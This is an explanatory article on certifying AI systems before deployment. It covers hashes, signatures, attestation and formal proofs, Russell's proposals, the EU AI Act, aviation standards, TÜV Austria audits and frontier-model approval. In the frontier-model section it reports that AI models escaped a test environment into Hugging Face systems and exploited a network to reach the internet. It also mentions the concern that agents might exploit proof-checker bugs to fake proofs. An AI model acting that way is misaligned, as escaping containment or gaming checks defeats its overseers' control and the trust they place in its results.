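# Certifying AI Systems Before Deployment: Regulators, AI Passports and Proof-Carrying Code

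## What it means to certify an AI system before use

Certification lets people rely on products they cannot examine themselves. An independent body checks a product against a stated standard and, if it passes, vouches for it in writing. Aircraft, medicines and nuclear reactors must pass checks of this general kind before use, and researchers, companies and officials are debating whether some AI systems should have to as well. Most of the debate concerns safety-critical uses, where a failure can kill or injure people or disable an essential service such as a power grid.

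*Conformity assessment*, a guide from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), defines certification as an independent body's written assurance that a product, process, service or system meets specific requirements. This assurance is called a certificate, and the body that issues or refuses it is the certifier. *Certification body*, a glossary entry from the European Union's railway agency (ERA), allows certifiers to be governmental or non-governmental. Some proposals for AI also use "certificate" to mean a mathematical proof that any computer can check, with no certifier involved.

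An AI system might set drug doses on a hospital ward. It reads each patient's weight, blood results and other medicines, works out how fast a drug should flow, and sends that rate to a pump. While its makers test it on old records, a wrong answer hurts nobody. Deployment, the start of real use, begins when a nurse connects the pump to a patient. Certification before deployment means that someone or something must first vouch that the system meets a specification, which is a precise statement of what the system must or must not do. A simple specification would cap the dose by body weight. If *w* is the patient's weight in kilograms and *m* is the largest safe hourly dose per kilogram, then the hourly dose *d* must satisfy *d* ≤ *m* × *w* for every patient record the system could receive.

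### Four questions for any regime

A certificate might cover only the model, which is the trained file of numbers that turns a patient's record into a dose, or the complete system, including the pump, the alarms and the software that fetches the blood results. The difference matters because a sound model will still give a dangerous dose if that software supplies another patient's results. A certificate can also be limited to a particular use, such as giving one drug to adults with a nurse within reach, or it can cover the developer instead of the product. Certification of developers is common. According to IAF's *What is certification?* (2021), from a former international forum of accreditation bodies, people most often associate certification with standards for management systems, such as ISO 9001. These standards deal with how an organisation runs its work, so a hospital cannot take such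 a certificate as assurance that a product's doses are safe.

Certification also requires an adequate standard. A machine that never gives any drug satisfies the weight rule above. So does one that treats weights in pounds as kilograms, at least by its own calculations, even though it gives up to 2.2 times the intended maximum. A usable standard would need a lower limit on the dose, rules about other medicines and some requirement on the input data. It might also set a pass mark in trials, such as agreement with experienced pharmacists in a given share of cases. A pass mark is easier to write down, but it gives the hospital less information about how the machine would treat an unusual patient.

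The third question is whose word or what evidence the certificate rests on. The developer could declare that the system complies, a government inspector or private laboratory could test it, or the developer could supply a proof. *Proof of Claims and Trustworthiness* (2024), part of a report by the NTIA, a US government agency that advises on telecommunications and information policy, treats an independent evaluation as a precondition of certification, so the developer's declaration alone would not be enough.

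Finally, a regime has to settle what happens to a system without a certificate. Under a voluntary scheme, the hospital may still buy it, and the certificate serves as a signal to cautious buyers. Under a compulsory scheme, the law forbids its sale or use, so certification becomes a form of licensing. NTIA thought a rigorous voluntary scheme could help buyers navigate the market, but that requiring certificates for all AI would be impractical because so many products will contain it. A stricter option is a technical barrier that prevents the pump, or the chip on which the model runs, from working with an uncertified system.

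### Hashes, signatures, attestation and proofs

A technical barrier needs a way for one machine to check a claim about another. Four tools recur in the proposals, and they establish quite different things.

A file hash is a short string of characters that a standard formula computes from a file. *Message digest*, a glossary entry from the US standards institute NIST, states that changing a single bit of the data produces a completely different hash. If the certificate for the dosing AI lists the hash of the model file, the hospital can compute the hash of its own copy and compare the two. If they match, the hospital has the file that the certifier examined. A mismatch shows only that the files differ, whether because of a harmless update or sabotage, so each new version needs a new certificate.

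The hash does not identify who approved the file, so engineers use a digital signature for that. The signer creates the signature with a secret private key and publishes a matching public key, which anyone can use to verify it. According to NIST's *digital signature*, verification establishes where the data came from and that nobody has altered it since. AI models usually consist of several files, some of them huge. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from the AI security industry coalition CoSAI, recommends that the producer hash the files, collect the hashes in one list and sign the list. The recipient verifies the signature, recomputes the hashes of the files on disk and accepts the model only if every one matches. In *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*, Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025) announced a free tool that does this for models of any size. They want users to check the signature each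 time they use a model.

The dosing model can have a valid signature and still be terrible at dosing. CoSAI concedes that signing alone does not guarantee performance, fairness or robustness. A producer or tester can sign a further claim, such as "model X has property P, as attested by identity A". The mathematics then guarantees that A made the claim. The hospital must still judge whether A is competent and honest, and if A turns out to have lied, the hospital's remedy is to stop trusting A.

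Attestation addresses the question of what the computer in the hospital basement is running, since a correctly signed file may sit on its disk while another program drives the pump. (In product standards, the word means any formal statement that a thing meets its requirements, as in *Attestation*, a glossary entry from the European data project Gaia-X. The computing sense is narrower.) *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, describes three roles. The attester is the machine under examination. A protected part of it measures the software, typically by hashing it, and signs the result. The verifier compares this evidence with the values it expects. The relying party, in this case the pump, uses the verifier's result to determine whether to accept the computer's commands. The paper's examples include a healthcare system that refuses to send patient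 records to a machine not known to be in a good state, and power-grid equipment that takes commands only from approved sources. Birkholz and colleagues add that a machine is in a good state only "for some value of 'good'", so someone has to decide what counts as good. Everyone who relies on the result also has to trust the protected part of the machine that does the measuring.

The last tool is the formal proof, which, unlike the others, can bear on what the software does. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines it as a mathematical proof checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. This takes so many steps that a computer program, called a proof checker, does it. The MIT lecture notes *6.S976/18.S996 Lecture 14* (2026) compare the arrangement to cryptography, in that a person or an AI searches for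 the proof by any means, and a small trusted checker then examines the result. Finding the proof may take years or a great deal of computing, but checking it is mechanical and doesn't depend on who wrote it. For the dosing AI, a proof of the weight rule would cover every possible patient record, while a trial covers only the records tested.

The method now works at a scale that would have seemed implausible a few years ago. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language for proofs that computers can check. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reported that one independent checker accepted the whole proof in under 28 minutes. Sutherland also used a hash, as described above, to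 confirm that the file stating the theorems was identical to one published by another project.

A proof can still mislead in two ways. The first is by proving the wrong thing. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem, the claim that no positive whole numbers satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is 3 or more. The lines look right, and Lean accepts them as a well-formed statement, but the statement is false because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. This is the same sort of mistake as the dosing rule that permits no dose at all. Of 290 AI-produced theorems that OpenAI released with Lean code, Xena also counted around 38 where the code did not state the main theorem of the accompanying paper, though OpenAI had never claimed that it did.

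The other weak point is the checker. In July 2026 a researcher published an invalid AI-assisted disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known open problem, and Lean's official checker accepted it. de Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the disproof exploited a programming error, and that a week-old copy of an independent checker also accepted it because of a second, unrelated error. Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour after they received the bug report. Lean now comes with four additional checkers, one of which includes a proof that its own reasoning is consistent (de Moura, 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*). In *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026), that checker's creator worries that AI agents might prefer to exploit a checker's bugs instead of finding a real proof, but had not seen one do so unasked.

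*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) deals with both weaknesses separately, relying on human experts to judge whether the statement is the right one and on several independent checkers to test whether the proof is valid. The proof checking works well. Judging the statement was comparatively easy in this case because mathematicians agree on what the Riemann hypothesis states, whereas doctors and engineers have no comparably settled statement of what a safe dosing system is.

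### Russell's proposal

*Written Testimony of Stuart Russell*, which the computer scientist submitted to a US Senate subcommittee on AI in July 2023, combines several of these tools in one proposal. Russell started from the rule for aviation, nuclear power and pharmaceuticals that the provider must show that a product meets stated safety criteria before anyone deploys or sells it. If the provider can't show this, he wrote, "so be it". For the near term he asked for ordinary regulation, with a new agency, licences for providers and a register of systems. He thought this need not be onerous, since about 50,000 new restaurants open in the US every year even though restaurants there need about ten kinds of permit.

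Licences bind only people who apply for them. Russell worried about bad actors who deliberately run dangerous systems, and he regarded policing the spread of software as essentially impossible. He thought hardware was more promising, since very few companies can make advanced chips and their factories cost tens of billions of dollars. He therefore suggested that computers check each piece of software before running it. Today's computers, which he called type A, run any software not known to be malicious, whereas type B computers would "run nothing unless it's known to be safe".

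Russell proposed that a type B machine could at first check software for the digital signature of an authorised producer, as many web browsers already do. Somebody would have to decide who is authorised, and he called such licensing authorities "cumbersome and potentially restrictive". He preferred software that comes with its own proof of safety, which the hardware can check efficiently, and cited proof-carrying code, a technique from the 1990s that he said was not yet widely adopted. An unknown programmer with a valid proof would then be treated the same as a large company. This is a real advantage, but somebody would still have to choose which property software must be proved to have, and whoever chooses it has much of the power of a licensing body.

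Russell admitted that the switch from type A to type B would be "a huge lift for governments, industry, and users". He thought software vendors could speed it up by releasing new versions that run only on type B machines. Russell's *Safe AI* slides describe the same mutual arrangement, in which hardware requires certified software and software requires certifying hardware. The larger difficulty, also raised in the testimony, was that nobody yet knew how to write a criterion that would exclude only those AI systems that threaten human existence.

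*Written Statement of Stuart Russell* (Russell, 2023), submitted to the Senate in December, is a shorter and in one respect more demanding version. It requires developers to "demonstrate rigorously to regulators" that their systems are safe before release. Since "safe" was too vague to prove, Russell would begin by requiring proofs that a system will not do certain plainly unacceptable things, namely copy itself, break into other computers, divulge classified information that bears on national security, or defame real people. Regulators would have any system that did any of these things shut down and taken off the market, and openly released models would need built-in code that lets a regulator terminate every copy. Russell called these conditions necessary but not sufficient. A dosing AI on the ward could meet all of them and still kill a patient with an overdose. It is also unclear how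 anyone would write "does not defame" in a form that a proof checker could use.

Supporters of public approval want a government authority to examine the riskiest systems and forbid their use until they pass. In comments that NTIA cites, OpenAI supported licences for future generations of the most capable models. Others want the government to license private certifiers, who would examine the systems. People who share Russell's dislike of licensing bodies would accept a machine-checked proof from anyone who can produce one. Another group is more concerned with enforcement and wants networks or chips to block any system that lacks valid credentials. Some of them call this an "AI passport", a term with no settled meaning. Opponents of compulsory certificates reply that licensing protects companies already in the market or, as the startup group Engine put it in comments to NTIA, builds them a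 "regulatory moat".

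## Certification by public authorities under product safety law

Supporters of public approval point out that governments already require it for other dangerous products. In 1937 an American company sold a liquid antibacterial drug made with a poisonous solvent, and more than 100 people died. The company had not tested the liquid for toxicity because no law required it to. The next year, Congress passed a law requiring such tests. In his testimony, Russell likewise proposes putting the burden of proof on AI developers.

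The burden of proof matters most when a product is poorly understood. If a regulator had to prove that the dosing AI was dangerous, the hospital could keep using it for as long as nobody had studied it. Requiring the maker to prove that it is safe keeps it off the ward until there is evidence, and makes the company that holds the training data and test results pay for the testing. Lawsuits also put some pressure on makers, but only after an injury, and a patient's family would struggle to show which of a model's millions of parameters was at fault.

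Approval also takes judgement, because an examiner has to decide whether the patients in a trial resembled those on the ward, and whether a tired nurse would notice a wrong dose in time. Neither question can be settled with the rule *d* ≤ *m* × *w*. A public authority can demand records that a buyer would never see, and it has to defend its decisions before courts and legislators. This is a good argument for having an examiner, but it depends on examiners knowing what evidence to ask for, which they are still working out for machine learning.

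### Two routes into the EU's high-risk class

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, extends product safety law to AI. Most of its duties fall on the provider, roughly the company that develops a system and markets it under its own name. The Act covers providers that sell in the EU, wherever they are established (Article 2, reproduced with the latest changes marked in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). It bans a few uses, leaves most AI unregulated, and requires "high-risk" systems to go through a conformity assessment before anyone sells or uses them.

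Article 6 has two routes into this class. The first is for products that already have their own EU safety laws, such as lifts, toys and medical devices. An AI system is high-risk if it is such a product, or a safety component of one, and the product needs an assessment by an outside body. The dosing AI would almost certainly be high-risk by this route, as a medical device.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a set of amendments in force since 27 July 2026, rewrote the definition of "safety component", which had proved hard to define. The term now covers any component meant to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, and any component whose failure would endanger them. AI that only adds convenience or efficiency is excluded. The failure test applies whatever the provider intended, so describing a dangerous component as a convenience feature does not exempt it.

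The other route is through a list of uses in Annex III of the Act. Most of them concern people's rights more than their physical safety: biometrics, education, employment, access to essential services, policing, migration, and courts and elections. But the list also includes safety components used to run electricity, gas, water and heating supplies, road traffic and critical digital infrastructure. A provider may argue that its system poses no significant risk, for example because the system performs only a narrow procedural task, but it must then document its reasoning and register the system.

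Aircraft, cars, trains and ships stay under their own safety laws, and the EU is supposed to add equivalent AI requirements to those laws over time. The 2026 amendments moved machinery into this group, and the Commission must draft AI requirements for machinery that apply by 2 August 2028.

### When a provider may assess itself

Articles 9 to 15 contain the technical requirements. The provider must manage risks throughout the system's life and use training and test data that represent the people the system will be used on and the places where it will be used. It must also write technical documentation, build in automatic logging, and give users instructions that state the system's accuracy and known limits. People must be able to oversee the system and stop it. Article 15 requires an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, but sets no number for any of them. The maker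 of the dosing AI therefore can't tell from Article 15 whether one bad dose in ten thousand is acceptable.

Article 43 determines who checks all this. In many cases it is the provider, and in some it is a notified body, an organisation that an EU state has designated for the task.

| Example | Who assesses it first | Rules apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Dosing AI in a medical device | The notified body that assesses the device | 2 August 2028 |
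| Safety component in an electricity network | The provider | 2 December 2027 |
| Remote face identification | The provider if it has fully applied harmonised standards, otherwise a notified body | 2 December 2027 |
| Software that ranks job applicants | The provider | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in an airliner | The aviation authority, under aviation law | No date in the Act |

Where a notified body is involved, it examines the provider's quality management and technical documentation, and it can have full access to the training and test data if it needs it. If the provider's tests don't satisfy the body, it must run its own. As a last resort, it can inspect the trained model. For products, the body adds these checks to the assessment that the product's own safety law already requires.

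Self-assessment is much lighter. The provider compares its own documents and development process with the requirements and signs a declaration that they match. The Act requires only this for AI that helps keep an electricity network running, which is odd because a failure could cut off power to a whole city. Such a system is not certified under NTIA's definition, which requires an independent evaluation. Some product makers can also avoid a notified body. If their sector's law allows self-assessment for those who follow harmonised standards, the 2026 text keeps that option, provided that they also follow AI standards covering all the technical requirements.

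Even the notified bodies are often private companies, so the state mostly approves and supervises them. Government officials examine systems themselves in a few cases. A public market surveillance authority takes the notified body's place for biometric systems that police or immigration authorities will use. Under the 2026 amendments, the Commission is responsible for any outside assessment of systems that its AI Office supervises, including many that a company builds on its own general-purpose model.

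Once a system passes, the provider signs an EU declaration of conformity and adds the CE marking, which shows that the product may be sold throughout the Union. National authorities can still inspect the system later, and can fine the provider or order a withdrawal. Providers must also register Annex III systems in an EU database, except for infrastructure systems, which go into national registers. AI that qualifies only through the product route does not have to be registered. A notified body's certificate lasts at most five years for products and four for Annex III uses, after which the body must reassess the system.

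A "substantial modification" requires a new assessment sooner. This is a change that the first assessment did not foresee and that affects compliance, or one that alters the system's intended purpose. If the maker of the dosing AI extended its use from adults to children, the maker would have to return to the notified body. Changes that the provider planned and documented in advance do not count as substantial modifications, even when the system keeps learning on the ward.

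### Late standards and missing examiners

No provider has yet had to pass any of these assessments, so any claim about how well the regime works is a prediction. The rules for Annex III systems were due to apply from August 2026 and those for products from August 2027. The European Union postponed both to the dates in the table because the standards were late and member states had been slow to set up their authorities and assessment systems.

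The delay also lets more systems onto the market without an assessment. If a provider has lawfully sold one unit of a system before the relevant date, it can keep selling that system without new certification as long as the design does not change significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. Other providers have an incentive to launch early and then avoid significant design changes.

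Harmonised standards are supposed to supply the detail that the Act leaves out. European standards bodies write them at the Commission's request, and authorities presume that a provider who follows one meets the corresponding legal requirement. The Commission asked two such bodies, CEN and CENELEC, for the high-risk standards in May 2023. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act*, a briefing last updated in October 2026, they missed the original April 2025 deadline and then an extended one in August 2025. By October 2026 only one harmonised standard, EN 18286, was ready. It became applicable on 14 October, according to the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert.

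EN 18286 sets out how organisations that provide AI systems should define, run and maintain a quality management system (CEN-CENELEC, *EN 18286 in the Spotlight*, 2026). Like ISO 9001, it therefore gives no assurance about the product itself. It also does little to help providers who want to use harmonised standards to assess themselves, because that option depends on standards for accuracy, data, oversight and the other technical requirements.

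CEN and CENELEC are private associations whose members will largely settle what "appropriate" accuracy means in practice, so the public has a reason to want to see how they work. In November 2026 the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the standard-setting process more transparent (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

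The designation of notified bodies is also behind schedule, although the rules on them have applied since August 2025. The 2026 amendments are meant to speed it up. A body seeking designation under both the AI Act and another product law can submit a single application if the product law provides for one. Bodies already designated under a product law may assess high-risk AI in their field for now, if the state has checked their independence and technical competence, but they must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. That deadline is about six months before the product rules start to apply, so whether these bodies are designated in time will depend largely on how quickly national authorities handle the applications.

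An applicant must also list the kinds of AI it is competent to examine, using a new set of codes. Separate codes cover systems that process images, text, signals or structured data. Another covers generative AI, and a catch-all code covers emerging technologies, including AI agents. A body qualified to examine image classifiers is therefore not automatically allowed to examine chatbots.

### Aircraft software and the broken chain

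Aviation has much more experience certifying software. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approve each new aircraft design themselves, though they delegate much of the detailed checking. For software, manufacturers usually follow DO-178C, an industry standard from 2011 that both agencies accept as a way to meet their rules.

DO-178C grades software from level A, where a failure could cause a crash, down to level E, where it would have no effect on safety. Level A software has to meet 71 objectives, and for 30 of them someone other than the developer must do the verification. Most of the work is connecting what the aircraft needs to what the computer executes, with no gaps. Engineers turn each system requirement into high-level software requirements, then into low-level requirements detailed enough to program from, and then into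 code. They must be able to trace every requirement forward to the code that implements it and the tests that check it, and every piece of code back to a requirement, so that the software has no functions the requirements don't call for.

A landing-gear alarm shows how this works. Suppose the requirement is to sound a warning when the aircraft is below 500 feet and the gear is not locked down. The code has one decision with two conditions. At level A, the tests must show that each condition can change the outcome by itself. Three tests are enough:

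- Below 500 feet with the gear unlocked, the alarm sounds.
- Above 500 feet with the gear unlocked, it stays silent.
- Below 500 feet with the gear locked, it stays silent.

Engineers write these tests from the requirements and then measure which parts of the code the tests run. If some code never runs, a test or a requirement is missing, or the code should not be there.

Suppose a neural network has to find the runway in a camera image. The requirement is easy to state, but nobody can break it down into low-level requirements from which a programmer could write the network's weights, the millions of numbers that determine its output. Instead, a training program adjusts the weights to fit example images. No engineer can say which requirement a given weight implements, or whether it also does something unwanted. Measuring code coverage doesn't help, because the program that runs the network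 mostly repeats the same few lines of multiplication and addition. A test with a single photograph may run nearly all of those lines but reveal almost nothing about how the network handles fog.

In 2019 SAE International and EUROCAE, which write technical standards for aviation, set up a joint committee on this problem. According to SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems*, the committee's first task was to work out why existing standards could not be relied on for AI. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the FAA, says the committee published that analysis in 2021 and a taxonomy in 2024.

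The guideline meant to fill the gap, numbered ARP6983 at SAE and ED-324 at EUROCAE, covers the development and assurance of aircraft systems that use machine learning. The committee released a draft for comment on 1 August 2025 (EUROCAE, *Open Consultation for ED-324*, 2025) and was then aiming to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE also planned a separate paper, due in mid-2027, on what the guideline lacks for reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. The finished guideline will help manufacturers only once EASA and the FAA accept it as a way to comply.

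EASA has developed an approach called learning assurance, and its 2024 guidance sets this out for systems that assist or work alongside people. The manufacturer first defines the conditions in which the network will operate, such as the types of runway, the weather and the angle of approach. It then derives requirements for the data and shows that the images cover those conditions. After training, it tests the network on images kept apart from the training set. It repeats the tests on the version that will run on the aircraft's computer, because converting a model can change its results. DO-178C still governs the ordinary software around the network. In effect, the data set takes over part of the role of low-level requirements, and manufacturers rely on statistical evidence where they cannot trace the network's behaviour to such requirements.

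In November 2025 EASA opened a consultation on its first proposed rules for trustworthy AI in aviation. The FAA's more cautious 2024 roadmap favours introducing AI step by step, starting with lower-risk uses, and distinguishes systems that stop learning before they enter service from those that keep learning in service. Since July 2026 the European Commission has had to take the AI Act's technical requirements into account when it writes aviation rules for AI safety components, but it does not have to apply them.

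### What TÜV Austria's auditors found

TÜV Austria, a testing and inspection company, began working with academic researchers in 2019 on a way to certify machine learning, and has since audited several systems in commercial use. *Functional trustworthiness of AI systems by statistically valid testing* (2023), a paper on the project, describes the project's certificate as the only one then on the market to cover both the development process and the quality of the finished product. *Safe and Certifiable AI Systems* (Schweighofer, Brune and colleagues, 2025) gives a fuller account of the method and of what went wrong in the audits.

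The auditors require a definition of the conditions in which the system will work, minimum performance levels based on the risks, and a statistical test on new cases drawn at random from those conditions. The definition has to include the sampling method, because the meaning of a score depends on it. In one of their examples, a system inspects metal parts for scratches, and 80% of the parts are blue and the rest red. On a simple random sample, the system could score 80% by judging every blue part correctly and every red part wrongly. If the auditors drew equal numbers of each colour, a score of 80% would mean that it judged at least 60% of the red parts correctly.

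Sample size can also decide whether a system passes. Suppose the required accuracy is above 90% and the system gets 94 out of 100 cases right. A system that is only 90% accurate would do at least that well by luck about 12% of the time. The auditors typically accept a 5% risk of this error, so the system fails. With 188 right out of 200, the score is still 94%, but the risk falls to about 3% and the system passes. Even then, the test supports only a modest claim, since the lower end of the confidence interval is 90.4%.

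Each extra requirement gives a system another chance to pass a test by luck. If a system falls just short of ten requirements and auditors test each one separately at the 5% level, the chance that it passes at least one test is about 40%, assuming the results are independent. Schweighofer and colleagues therefore recommend stricter limits for each test when there are several.

Many of the failures they found in practice were more basic. One typical mistake was to train and test a system only on data from Germany, Austria and Switzerland when customers would use it across Europe. Some developers had imitated difficult operating conditions with image filters instead of photographing them. Others had put frames from the same video into both the training and the test data, which lets a model score well by recognising what it has already seen. The same thing happened in a well-known research project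 on detecting pneumonia, which split 112,120 chest X-rays at random although they came from only 30,805 patients. When the researchers later kept each patient's images together, performance dropped. An outside examiner with access to the data can catch such errors, which is probably the best practical evidence for having one.

The auditors acknowledge that they can describe the intended conditions only in words, which informed readers will interpret slightly differently. To decide whether test data are representative, they fall back on the legal idea of an "average informed user". The AI Act requires representative data but doesn't define exactly what that means for complex data sets. Supporters of public authorities can fairly say this confirms that certification needs judgement, but it also means that two competent examiners could disagree about the same system.

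A passing score holds only for the conditions the auditors sampled. If those conditions change, performance can drop by any amount, so the auditors also require monitoring and a fallback for unfamiliar inputs. The auditors also test resistance to inputs altered to fool the model, but Schweighofer and colleagues acknowledge that defences still struggle against attackers who know how the model and its defences work. They left tampering with training data, attacks on privacy and deliberate misuse for future versions of the catalogue.

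The certificate has no official standing under the AI Act. It certifies that a system meets the requirements in TÜV Austria's own catalogue, and the company could not offer it in place of a notified body's assessment, although Schweighofer and colleagues expect the method to satisfy the coming standards. According to *Practical Application and Limitations of AI Certification Catalogues* (2025), a review of several such schemes, the first version of TÜV Austria's catalogue focused on low-risk uses of supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples with known answers. A system that sends doses directly to a patient's pump would have been well outside that scope.

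## Government approval of frontier models before release

Under product safety law, a notified body would examine the dosing AI as a medical device. But its maker may have built it on a general-purpose model from another company, and thousands of other products may run on the same model. A flaw in that model could affect all of them, and an examiner who sees only one product is unlikely to find it. Someone planning a cyberattack or a biological weapon can also ask the model for help directly, without using a certified product, so examiners of pumps or power grids wouldn't see the problem. This is why some legislators, campaigners and AI companies want the government to examine frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, before developers release them.

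### Why a model is harder to examine than a product

TÜV Austria's method requires defining the conditions in which a system will work, and nobody can do that for a frontier model. The same model drafts contracts, tutors children and searches code for security flaws, so a pass rate averaged over everything it does would be of little use to a hospital. Most proposals would therefore test only whether the model could cause one of a few named catastrophes. Anthropic (2026), the company that makes the Claude models, proposed in its *Advanced AI Framework* that developers test for risks including biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control over the AI. This makes the testing manageable, but a model could pass every test and still be terrible at choosing drug doses, so the dosing AI would still need its own assessment.

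Examiners also lack an agreed scale of danger. Aviation grades software by what would happen if it failed, but frontier AI has no equivalent, even for a narrow problem such as jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting round a model's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) acknowledges that developers have no common way to describe how severe a jailbreak is, and that governments have no agreed standard for when to act. Anthropic is drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a jailbreak on how much it adds to what an attacker can do with existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort an attack then needs, and how easily other people could find the technique. The proposal does not give a score at which a government should take a model off the market.

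The third difficulty is timing. A model can do harm inside the laboratory, and a permit to release it does not govern what happens while its developer is still testing it. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the cybersecurity skills of its own models when they broke out of the test environment and into some systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*. In September, another internal OpenAI model exploited a badly configured network to get limited access to the internet, and OpenAI paused some training while it improved its safeguards, according to Lorica's *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation* (2026). The July escape is a particular problem for supporters of approval because it happened during the kind of test that an approval regime would require.

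### What the states require now

California, New York and Illinois already have laws on frontier models that rely on transparency, published safety frameworks and incident reports, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). None of these laws requires developers to get permission before release.

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) came first, in 2025, and inspired the other two laws. It requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and to report serious incidents to the state. Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, call this an answer to an "evidence dilemma", in which legislators may lock in rules that don't work if they act too early, but leave people exposed to serious risks if they wait. SB 53 lets companies design their own precautions, because they have most of the expertise,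 and gives public bodies ways to check what the companies report. The evidence can inform stricter laws later.

The American Enterprise Institute similarly considers compulsory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. Its argument against detailed rules is persuasive, since EU standards bodies have already missed two deadlines for theirs. But a developer can comply with a transparency law by accurately describing weak precautions, and it can release a new model it considers safe enough without waiting for an official to agree. Ziosi and colleagues don't regard SB 53 as the final word either, and want California to get better at evaluating models and make sure it hears about serious incidents. The Institute for Law & AI notes recent assessments that state laws may be poorly suited to events like the July escape, though OpenAI did disclose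 that one publicly and to the EU's AI Office.

### The June 2026 shutdown

In June 2026 the US government blocked two frontier models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, without any certification procedure. Anthropic had released both on 9 June. They shared an underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. In the preceding weeks, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and several private organisations had helped Anthropic attack Fable 5's safeguards for thousands of hours in total, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). None of this testing ended in a formal decision on whether the model could go on sale.

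On the evening of 11 June, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called administration officials about a report in which its researchers had bypassed the safeguards. At 1 p.m. the next day, the government phoned Anthropic and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down, according to a company source quoted in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). A written order followed at 5:21 p.m., and users had lost access by about 10 p.m.

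The order was an export control, a type of rule that normally limits what companies may supply to other countries. It barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using the models, including Anthropic's own foreign staff. The order did not tell Anthropic to switch the models off, but the company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everybody. Nolan (2026) reports in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down Anthropic's model* that the US government had never before used export controls to halt a commercial AI model already in wide public use.

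The two sides disagree about what led to the order. White House adviser David Sacks said that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and issued the order reluctantly after he refused. Anthropic said that the letter gave no details of the security concern, and that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which essentially consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. Nolan also mentions a report that officials suspected a Chinese-linked group had used the technique, but the basis for their suspicion was unclear.

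The published technical evidence favours Anthropic, though most of it comes from Anthropic. The company found that less capable models could identify the same software flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also written code that showed how to exploit a flaw, and all eight other models that Anthropic tried could do the same. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and read the Amazon report at Anthropic's invitation, told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report's contents. But a source familiar with the government's thinking said that nothing would have happened if Anthropic had taken the report seriously and moved to fix the problem or pause access. Within three weeks Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases but also rejected harmless requests from programmers more often.

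On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for more than 100 US companies and federal agencies (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). It lifted the controls on 30 June. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, report malicious activity, and cooperate with the government on protocols for these and future models (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls if the company failed to meet these commitments or circumstances changed.

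This resembles a conditional licence, but nobody had published a standard for granting or withdrawing it. An administration official said that any future model at the level of Mythos would have to go through the government first, and one person familiar with the matter called the result "a de-facto licensing regime". OpenAI soon limited its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners at the government's request. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that the episode could discourage companies from being open with the government about their models. That would be a serious problem, because any examiner depends on the developer for much of its evidence.

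The episode shows that a government can block a model within a day if it has a legal power it can use, even one designed for another purpose. But the power was poorly suited to this case. As written, the order would have cut off a British hospital while leaving an American criminal free to use the jailbreak. Al Carns, a British MP, said that UK hospitals had been using Fable 5. Withdrawing a model can therefore itself be dangerous, and a proper revocation procedure would have to give such users warning or a fallback. Such a procedure would also have forced the government to state what it had found and let Anthropic answer. It might have taken longer, though, and with a really dangerous jailbreak a few hours could matter. A sensible law would probably allow an emergency suspension but require the government to justify it within days.

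### The federal proposals

No federal law requires developers to evaluate risks before release, as the Future of Life Institute's *AI Threat Prevention Act* points out. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns on dangerous technologies, published this proposed bill on 4 December 2026. The bill would require independent safety tests before anyone uses or deploys the systems it covers, and would ban the most dangerous ones.

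Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating their own bill in September. They had not published a text, so *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarises a Reuters report on the bill's terms. Developers would have a duty to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks, and the government could block certain models it judged unsafe.

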